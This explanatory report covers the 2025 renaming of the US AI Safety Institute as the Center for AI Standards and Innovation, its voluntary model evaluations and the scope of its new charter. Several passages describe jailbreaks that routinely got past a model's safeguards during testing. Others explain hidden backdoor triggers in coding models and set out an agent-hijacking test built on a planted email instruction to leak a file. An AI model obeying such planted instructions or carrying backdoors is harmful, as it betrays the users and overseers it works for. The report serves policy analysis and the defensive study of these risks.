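# The 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

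## What was the AI Safety Institute doing before June 2025?

The US AI Safety Institute was a small federal office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies building them. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new list of duties (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The office, which has stayed within NIST throughout, has been called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* since autumn 2026.

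### A measurement agency

NIST is a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. Its staff develop test methods and technical guidelines and help industries agree on common standards. They do not license products or fine companies. A company has to follow a NIST guideline only when someone else, such as a regulator, a government buyer or a customer with a contract, requires it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide it published in January 2023 for organizations that build or use AI, was also a "voluntary resource" (NIST, 2024). Congress had passed no law giving any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted the day after Lutnick's announcement.

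The institute's lack of power helps with testing, because a company risks less by giving an unreleased product to an agency that cannot punish it for the result. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), a think-tank commentary, cites face recognition as the precedent. Since 2017 NIST has evaluated algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and racial background, so buyers can compare brands. The precedent applies only in part, because a face-matching algorithm has one task and a known right answer, while nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model might do.

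### Executive Order 14110

The institute grew out of President Biden's AI policy, especially *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed more than 50 agencies to take more than 100 specific actions, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Its first principle was that AI must be safe and secure, which Biden said required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" before systems went into use.

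Much of the order's safety section concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models, trained on broad data, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

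NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including guidelines for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. It also had to start developing benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, but neither task imposed any requirements on companies.

A separate part of Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. It told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, on who held the models' weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output), and on the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training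 data were mainly biological sequences. The general threshold reportedly exceeded the computing power used to train any model in use in 2023, and an analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites found one model past it by May 2025, xAI's Grok-3.

Biden's executive order assigned NIST's tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced the institute during the AI Safety Summit in Britain. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would support the department's responsibilities under the order, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for safety, security and testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers.

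President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting requirements. He then ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. The order had prompted the institute's creation, but the institute continued to operate under its old name for about four more months.

### Mission and goals

In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision, a short statement of its philosophy and plans. The U.S. Department of Commerce summarized it in two principles, that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that "AI safety depends on science". The American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes the mission as advancing the "science, practice, and adoption of AI safety" across a spectrum of risks, including those to "national security, public safety, and individual rights".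 The vision document set three goals: to advance the science, to develop and spread good practices, and to support the institutions and communities that coordinate on AI safety.

The institute's mission was broad. It gave individual rights the same standing as national security, and the word "including" left room for other risks. The institute's leaders also argued that safety supports innovation. When they announced their first agreements with companies, in August 2024, the director called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", and NIST said the institute's purpose was to help "accelerate safe AI innovation". The institute was making this claim well before Lutnick added "innovation" to its name.

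### How a voluntary test worked

Since the institute could not require companies to provide their models, its testing depended on their cooperation. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation* outlined the terms. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, would work with the company to research ways of evaluating and reducing risks, and planned to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memorandums as not legally binding. NIST did not announce any power to delay a release or any penalty for a company that stopped cooperating.

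The testing of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an example of the full procedure. The institute (US AISI in its own documents) tested the model jointly with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes what they did.

1. **Access.** Anthropic let both institutes use the model for a limited period before its release on 22 October 2024. The company confirmed the joint test in its own *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.
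2. **Tests.** Each institute ran its own tests, in biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Some tests were plain questions with known answers. In others the model worked as an agent, using software tools step by step to complete a task. Scientists also probed it by hand, and machine-learning specialists tried to talk it into answering malicious requests.
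3. **Private feedback.** The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the public could use the model.
4. **Publication.** On 19 November, four weeks after the release, they published a summary and a longer technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). They did not publish everything: the British institute held back its biology results.

The testers compared the new model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. A score means little alone, but if a model that anyone can already use does just as well, the new one probably adds little danger. The main numerical results follow.

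| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges, share solved | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level, share solved | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, average score (100% = best human improvement) | US AISI | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks, share solved | UK AISI | 66% | 64% |
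| General reasoning tasks, share solved | UK AISI | 47% | 35% |

The apparent step backwards in the first row is a difference of one challenge out of 40, with 13 solved against 14. NIST warned that small differences of this kind may fall within the margin of error. In biology, the American testers found the model about level with the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions and mostly well below human experts. When they gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts. Its performance depended on the tools it had, which makes it hard to sum up what the model can do in a single number.

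US AISI tested the safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and in most cases the jailbreaks worked on the version it tested. UK AISI also used private jailbreaks and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems, so the problem was not unique to Anthropic. NIST added that a company may have other defenses against misuse, so the results did not establish how risky the model was.

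A second joint test, of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December 2024, shows the second step in more detail. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that staff first ran trials on a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the test that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They adjusted the prompts and software, then ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development set, fixed what they could and ran everything again.

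In an agent task, the testers' software sent the model a description of the job, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in a sandbox (a Linux environment closed off from other systems) and added the output to the next prompt. On the 40 cybersecurity challenges, each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the challenges in at least one of its ten attempts (a measure called Pass@10), and the best comparison model solved 35%. The average success rates for a single attempt were 35% and 30%. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

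The ten-point gap between the two models amounts to four challenges out of 40. The testers measured uncertainty by the standard error, which they computed as the standard deviation across N tasks divided by √(N − 1). For 40 pass-or-fail tasks and a score of 45%, that is about eight percentage points. Both models faced the same challenges, which makes the comparison more reliable than the error bars alone suggest, but the sample is still small. The testers also spent far less on each task than a human doing the same work would have cost, so a determined user might have got more out of the model than they did.

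The two institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and it did not yet have all the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. The decision to release the model remained OpenAI's, and the institutes told readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release".

### What it had published by January 2025

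The institute was fourteen months old in January 2025, and its public output was modest. Besides the vision document and the two joint evaluations, it had assembled a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups to help develop guidelines. In November 2024 the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. NIST also worked on labelling synthetic content and on harmful bias, partly outside the institute.

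The institute's most substantial guidance was NIST AI 800-1, voluntary guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute revised the draft after comments from more than 70 experts, adding long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, and adapting the advice for developers who release their models openly.

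The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers deliberate harm but not accidents. Its scope includes weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. It recommends that developers identify how someone might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do this.

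The draft focuses throughout on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. As an example, Brookings cites a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, which found some evidence that the language models of the time might not help an unskilled attacker build a biological or chemical weapon any more than the internet alone would. The draft says marginal risk is hard to measure because a model usually helps with only some of the steps toward a real attack, a test may not predict behavior outside the laboratory, and safeguards are "often underdeveloped and brittle". The Claude test had found the same weakness in safeguards two months earlier.

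The draft cited as its authority the National AI Initiative Act, Executive Order 14110, and an October 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security that named the institute and assigned it to produce such guidance. Trump revoked the executive order five days after the draft came out. The comment period ran until 15 March 2025, and NIST's list of the body's publications includes the second draft but no final version.

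### An office without a statute

The Commerce Department set up the institute by administrative decision, and Congress never passed a law creating it. In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024), with the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, gave the Senate Commerce Committee a letter from 50 organizations asking Congress to authorize the institute. The first title of a bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, began with a section on the institute. Members of the House tried to establish and fund it through an appropriations bill.

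None of these efforts produced a statute, and in March 2025 Brookings still described the institute as temporary. In *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the institute's funding for the 2024 fiscal year at $10 million, less than any of the comparable institutes in Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore had announced. The group also warned that without a law, the department could change the institute's scope or abolish it on its own.

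## What did the Commerce Department announce, and what does the new charter say?

In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the institute but changed its scope without a vote in Congress, one of the two outcomes the Center for AI Policy had warned of. Howard Lutnick made the change in a press release. The institute's supporters had feared worse, because it had already lost its director and, according to press reports, had narrowly escaped deep staff cuts.

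### January to May 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, in *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was fifty-ninth on the list, between one on Covid-19 vaccination rules and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump complained about diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, but did not mention AI.

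Two instructions further down did bear on the institute. Trump told his domestic and economic policy chiefs to review whatever the government had done under the revoked orders. He also told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued, including the October 2024 memorandum that had told the institute to write guidance.

Three days later, he set out his own AI policy in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Its aim was to preserve and extend American "dominance" in AI, for the sake of national security, economic competitiveness and "human flourishing". His advisers had 180 days to write an action plan to achieve this. Three White House officials (the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and identify any actions that were, or might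 be, obstacles to the new policy. The agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as the law allowed.

Trump did not name the institute in the order. But Commerce had set it up to help carry out Executive Order 14110, so it fell within the review, and all three outcomes were possible. Lutnick's June changes look like a revision in this sense, though his press release refers only to "the direction of President Trump" and cites neither order.

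By mid-February neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head, as Meyer noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February.

At about the same time, the administration cancelled the institute's trip to the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) relied on three unnamed sources, two of them close to the planning. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, and the White House's science office sent two officials. Plans to send other Commerce staff and Homeland Security officials also fell through, so the decision is weak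 evidence of hostility to the institute in particular. The absence was still awkward, because Commerce had announced the institute at the first summit in the series. In Paris, Vance called for less regulation of AI.

On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, choosing people still on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal agencies. The institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, and Meyer judged it "effectively done for". But in late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described the institute as having narrowly dodged the cuts.

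Lutnick had given some reason to expect a milder outcome. At his confirmation hearing in January, he praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI, as Meyer recounts, and asked for "a light-touch model" for AI like the standards-based one that had worked in cybersecurity. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that he made this comparison repeatedly. He wanted the United States to set standards that the rest of the world would follow. He had thus outlined most of his June announcement at the hearing.

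OpenAI made a similar proposal in March, in its comments on the planned action plan. The company suggested "reimagining" the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government for American AI companies. Carvao, a former IBM executive at Harvard Kennedy School, later quoted the passage.

The first public sign of a new name came on 29 May, when Axios reported that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the body kept largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. Five days later Lutnick announced that it would instead be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither he nor the department has publicly explained the change.

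### The announcement of 3 June

In the U.S. Department of Commerce press release, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". He said the center would evaluate and "enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while ensuring that the systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

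The complaint is hard to match to anything the institute had done. The institute had no power over companies, and the reporting duty, the part of Biden's policy that did bind them, had lapsed in January. Lutnick gave no example of censorship either. This is speculation, but he may have meant federal work on bias and disinformation, since Trump's Executive Order 14179 had called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

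Lutnick described the center that evening at a black-tie dinner in Washington, before about 300 people from government, the technology industry and universities. According to *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), by the dinner's host, Washington AI Network, he called it "a standards place" where people would go voluntarily. A second account by the host (Washington AI Network, 2025) quoted him promising developers "clear, trusted guidelines—without unnecessary regulation". Although the new name omits "safety", Lutnick still used "safe" to explain the center's purpose. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which excerpts Deadline's report on the dinner, quotes the questions he imagined people might bring to the center: "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?"

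The most direct explanation of why "safety" was dropped from the name comes from a local outlet, The Georgetown Dish. In its *Washington Dresses Up for AI*, Lutnick tells the guests that his department is rethinking the institute because AI safety is more or less a matter of opinion, while the department's business is standards, with cybersecurity its best success. The host's version does not include that remark, but it does include the sentence that follows it, about embracing "what we're great at", which makes the local report easier to believe.

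The reason given at the dinner, that the old approach was subjective, differs from the one in the press release, which was that it restricted companies. The complaint about subjectivity has some merit, because people disagree about what counts as safe and how much risk is acceptable. But the institute had mostly stayed out of that argument. For instance, it published o1's test scores without calling the model safe. Testers who replace the word "safety" with "security" still have to decide which tasks to set and how high a score should cause concern.

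Accounts also differed on whether the institute had survived. The dinner's host wrote that Trump was "closing" it, while the department described a reform. A week later, in a slide dated 10 June for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2025) also said that Lutnick had "announced plans to reform" the institute and that the center would stay within NIST.

### The six duties

This report calls the rest of the press release the charter, although no statute or regulation backs it. It first gives the center a general role as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. This may not have been a new role, since FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* listed it among the institute's existing functions. The role resembles OpenAI's "front door" but is narrower than that phrase might suggest. A company can bring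 a model to the center for testing, but nothing in the press release lets the center answer for other agencies or exempt a company from their rules.

The first of the six duties that follow is to work with other parts of NIST to write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the *security* of AI systems. The center is also to help industry develop voluntary standards, working with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs its own AI programs. Carvao distinguishes security, which concerns the technical and operational side of a system, from safety, which can extend to the system's effects on society. The theft of a model's weights is a security failure, while a model that gives some patients worse medical advice than others could be called a safety failure, but hardly a security one. Much of the institute's work, including its draft guidance on misuse, fits under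 both terms.

The center is also to make voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. Of its duties, this is the closest to the institute's old core work. The center should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which Lutnick did not define, though he gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Because the evaluations are unclassified, another agency would presumably handle any test that needs secret information, such as details of a weapon's design.

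This duty leaves out some of the most important features of the earlier testing. Lutnick did not specify whether the center should test models before release, give developers private feedback, or publish its findings. He did not rule any of this out, so it depends on what the center and each company agree on.

The third duty is to assess what American and "adversary" AI systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and how the international competition stands. The press release does not list the adversaries. The center has the new task of working out how far ahead or behind other countries are. In its test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institute had compared only American models. Measuring adoption is closer to market research than to laboratory testing, because it means finding out who downloads or buys a model.

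A separate duty covers the risks of using an adversary's AI, including security vulnerabilities, "malign foreign influence", and "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A coding model might write sound software for nearly everyone but add a security flaw when the request mentions a certain organization. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only the normal behavior.

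Lutnick told the center to look for covert behavior only in adversaries' systems. Biden's order had listed evading human control through deception as a danger of powerful models, regardless of where they were made. The center could still look for such behavior in American models, since the press release mentions earlier finding "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", but this is not among its six duties.

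The fifth duty, coordination with other agencies, changes little. The center is to develop evaluation methods and run assessments with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The institute had already drawn on security agencies' experts for its o1 test. Lutnick introduced his list with "including", so the center may work with other agencies, though he named none that deals with health, consumer protection or civil rights. Within Commerce, the center is to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

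Finally, the center is to represent American interests abroad. It must "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work with the Information Technology Laboratory to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The word "dominance" comes from Trump's policy in Executive Order 14179. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described the advocacy against foreign rules as new, but noted that the institute had also talked to allied governments about a level playing field for companies. The institute's stated goal abroad, however, was coordination on safety, and it had no instruction to oppose other countries' laws.

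### The charter beside the earlier mission

The table below compares the charter with the institute's stated mission and its work up to January 2025. Several duties are split into separate rows because their parts did not all change in the same way. "Absent" means only that the charter does not mention the item.

| June 2025 charter | The institute's earlier mission or work | Change |
|---|---|---|
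| Primary point of contact for industry on testing and research | Same role, by FedScoop's account | Kept |
| Guidelines for the security of AI systems | Guidelines for AI safety, including misuse | Narrowed |
| Help for industry with voluntary standards | Help with standards for safety, security and testing | Kept |
| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept |
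| Unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Evaluations under a mission that also covered public safety and individual rights | Narrowed |
| Assessing the capabilities of US systems | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Kept |
| Assessing adversaries' systems, foreign adoption and international competition | No stated equivalent | Added |
| Looking for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No stated equivalent | Added |
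| Coordinating with defense, energy, security and intelligence agencies | Security agencies' experts reviewed test transcripts | Kept |
| Opposing burdensome foreign regulation; US dominance of standards | No stated equivalent | Added |
| Not mentioned | Coordination with other countries' safety institutes | Absent |
| Not mentioned | Individual rights and public safety as aims | Absent |
| Not mentioned | Ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Absent |
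| Not mentioned | Test environments for outside researchers | Absent |

Few of these changes explicitly remove anything. Lutnick dropped the old name and announced that some unnamed standards would no longer limit innovators. He did not withdraw the draft guidance on misuse, cancel the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, or dissolve the consortium. A June commentary in Tech Policy Press noted that the consortium was continuing "for now", but warned that a focus on national security threats would push aside research on bias and discrimination.

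The British government had been more explicit when it renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February. Meyer reports that it announced the institute would stop working on bias and the spread of disinformation. Readers of Lutnick's announcement had to compare two documents and infer from the omissions which work had ended.

Lutnick did not limit the center to these six tasks, so the omitted work is not forbidden. But the staff of a small office must choose how to spend their time, and an official who wanted to build test environments for university researchers could no longer cite a line in the mission that calls for it.

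Some of the old program continues without the word "safety". NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, a summary of the 2024 vision, lists problems for the institute to solve, including a lack of standard metrics for the most advanced AI, underdeveloped testing methods, and too little coordination at home and abroad. Lutnick told the center to measure the security of AI systems, develop evaluation methods, and coordinate with other agencies. Those instructions address many of the same problems, but coordination abroad now has a quite different purpose.

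### First reactions

Many early observers saw mostly continuity. FedScoop saw the new name as a shift from "safety" toward rapid development, but found the body's primary role "more or less the same". MeriTalk understood Lutnick to mean that the center would not abandon safety concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind the 2024 letter asking Congress to authorize the institute, welcomed the change most warmly. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and attributed it to bipartisan support. Carson added that lawmakers now had to give the center enough money and authority.

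Carson was probably comparing the announcement with what he had feared. In February, when the layoffs seemed imminent, he had called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". After months of trying to keep the office open, he had good reason to praise the government for keeping it, and little reason to dwell on the wording. He was also right that the charter includes the agreements, the evaluations and the work with other agencies.

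In his first reading of the announcement, published the next day, 4 June, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because innovators were to be free of standards while the center held their systems to national security standards. "These standards" seems to refer to the censorship and regulations in the previous sentence, so Lutnick may have meant that the bad standards would go and the good ones would stay. He also promised that the center would ensure that commercial systems are secure, but gave it no means of doing so. The center can test a model if the developer agrees, and it can tell the developer what it found.

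Carvao was not hostile to the change, but he questioned whether security would be enough. He had long argued for standards written in partnership with industry, and he thought the center was well placed to help produce them. He wanted Congress to authorize and fund the center permanently, with a mission that reflected more people's views.

A month later he was more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) saw the new name as a choice between two visions of AI governance, one based on public accountability and reducing long-term risk, the other on speed and competitiveness. In their view, a focus on security is easier to document and measure but may be too narrow, while "safety" implies a commitment to limiting harm in general, including catastrophic harm. They asked who would define the center's standards and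 what would happen to the safety protocols the institute was meant to develop.

They also argued that the government was ignoring civil society, citing their analysis of 10,068 public comments on the AI action plan. Close to 94% of the civil society respondents emphasized the public interest, responsible AI and safety, and 41% of the submissions from large technology companies favored accelerationism, roughly the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. These figures are weak evidence about the renaming, because the comments concerned a different document and came from people who had chosen to write in. By the same analysis, most of the large companies' submissions did not favor accelerationism.

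Carson focused largely on what the center would do, while Carvão's group focused on its purpose, so both readings can be correct. An evaluation of a model's cyber skills might run the same way under either name. The difference would be in which evaluations the center chose to run.

The Axios report is some reason not to read very much into the name. If the draft with "Safety" in the title had largely the same duties as the institute, then officials were willing in late May to keep both the word and most of the work, and they may have dropped the word later for reasons that had little to do with the duties. But Axios relied on one person's description of the draft, and the department has not published the text, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the duties about adversaries and foreign regulation were already there on 29 May or were added with the new name.

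## What counts as a demonstrable risk, and what does the phrase leave out?

In the charter, Lutnick gave the center's staff a single sentence on how to choose their evaluations, telling them to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted those words three days after the announcement. The center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, repeats them unchanged, and neither version defines "demonstrable".

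### Reading the sentence

"Such as" makes the three fields examples, so the center may test for other dangers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI described its joint tests with the American and British institutes as covering cyber, chemical-biological and "other national security relevant domains", though some of that work may predate the charter. "Focus" also leaves some room for other work. The sentence applies only to the center's evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, not to its guidelines or its comparisons of American and foreign models.

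Two of the examples, cybersecurity and biosecurity, are names for protection rather than risks. The implied danger is presumably that a model will help someone break into computers or spread a disease. In all three fields, the obvious danger is that a person will misuse a model. None of the examples refers to the separate problem of a model that does harm when nobody asked it to.

A "demonstrable" risk can mean one that someone can show with a test today, even if nobody has suffered any harm, or, more strictly, one that has already caused harm.

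The wording favors the looser reading. "Demonstrable" ordinarily means that something can be demonstrated, and the charter's previous sentence concerns capabilities that "may" pose risks. Biosecurity is also an odd example on the stricter reading, because no attack appears to have settled whether AI models meaningfully help people develop bioweapons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger center, lists "Does this model provide meaningful uplift for bioweapons development?" among the questions that policymakers still need to answer.

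The best support for the stricter reading is Lutnick's reported remark at the June dinner that AI safety is more or less a matter of opinion, because actual damage is harder to dismiss as opinion than a laboratory score. But if the center waited for damage before calling a risk demonstrable, most of its tests would be of little use.

Under the looser reading, the center's scope grows as testing improves, which Lutnick may not have intended. If researchers devise a sound test for models that conceal what they are doing, concealment becomes a demonstrable risk without any change to the charter. Because the center's staff develop tests themselves, they can partly set the center's scope.

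### Three ways to demonstrate a risk

The simplest method is a capability test, such as the hacking challenges the institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft, open for comment until March 2026, in which the center collected practices for running such tests automatically. A recent example is DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale published through a partnership with the center. It should help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A high score on a capability test shows that the model has some knowledge or skill, but not whether an untrained person could make use of it.

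An uplift study addresses that by testing people. Researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and without it.

A hijacking test concerns a different danger, that an outsider will take control of someone else's AI agent. Testers might ask an agent to sort a mailbox of invented messages, one of which contains a planted instruction to send a confidential file to a stranger. If the agent sends the file, the attack has worked. The testers repeat this with many attacks and report the share that succeed.

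Each trial has a clear result, because the file either left the mailbox or did not. But an agent that resists every attack on the list may still fall for a new one. This is a reason to hold red-teaming competitions, in which participants invent new attacks. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* recommends them for finding out how secure AI systems are. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists agent hijacking among the risks that the center's Agent Security team assesses.

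### An uplift study in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and ask them to plan a harmless procedure that resembles one step of a dangerous one. Half of them, chosen at random, may use only the internet, and the other half may also use a new AI model. Expert judges, who do not know which group each plan came from, accept 20 of the 100 plans from the first group and 35 of the 100 from the second.

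The uplift is 35% − 20% = 15 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100), or about 6.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 27 points. The model probably helped, but the researchers can't tell whether it helped a little or a lot.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging such trials by four kinds of validity that social scientists already use, plus a fifth principle about transparency and repeatability. Roughly, the four concern whether the difference is statistically real, whether the model caused it, whether the task represents what the researchers care about, and whether the result carries over to other people and settings. The invented study does reasonably well on the first two. Drawing lots makes it unlikely that the second group had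 more able people.

The study is much weaker on whether its task represents a real attack. Suppose an attack takes five steps, each as hard as the one in the study, and the steps succeed or fail independently. Without the model, a person completes all five with a probability of 0.20⁵, or about 0.03%. If the model helps equally with every step, the probability is 0.35⁵, or about 0.53%, sixteen times as high. If it helps with only one step, the probability is about 0.06%, less than twice as high. The trial's result is consistent with both, and in either case more than 99% of attempts fail. Whether a sixteenfold increase in a very small probability is alarming depends on how many people would try and how much damage a success would do, and the trial measured neither.

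The choice of comparison matters just as much. Suppose the first group had been allowed to use last year's public model and 30 of its plans had passed. The uplift would be 5 points, with an interval from about −8 to 18, so the researchers could not rule out zero. This uplift is the new model's marginal risk, which the institute's 2025 draft on misuse emphasized. Marginal risk is a fair measure of what one release adds, but a series of releases could each add too little to detect and still add a lot together.

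A result near zero would not show that the model is safe, either. The volunteers may have used it badly, a trained chemist might get more out of it, and the developer may update it next month. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report based on interviews with 16 practitioners, identifies some emerging remedies, including standard task libraries and evaluation systems that track versions. These would make studies easier to repeat and compare, but would not show how many attackers there are.

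Even biosecurity risk, one of Lutnick's examples, is only partly demonstrable. Researchers can demonstrate that a model helps with a task, but they have to argue that this help creates a risk.

### What the charter does not mention

The most conspicuous omission is loss of human control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and, at worst, they can no longer stop or correct it. Another omission is deception by models, except for covert behavior in adversaries' systems.

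The third omission is AI-driven AI research, meaning the use of models to develop better models. If this speeds up progress, governments will have less time to respond to everything else. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this ability in 2024, and IFP expects the ability to keep increasing.

The charter also leaves out effects on society, such as lost jobs or people's dependence on AI for company. The center's Applied Systems team does study one part of this, through uplift studies of productivity at work. When NIST announced an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, it gave "workforce or productivity uplift" as an example of what the research might help measure. Studying whether AI makes office workers faster could also help show whether employers will need fewer of them. But the center's stated aim is closer to promoting AI than to finding harm. In a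 March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

### The argument over a narrow focus

Lutnick's argument at the dinner was in effect about measurability, and even his critics Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka conceded that security is easier to measure than safety. This is true of a hijacking test but less true of bioweapons, as the uplift example shows. A risk may also look unmeasurable because nobody has yet paid for the research.

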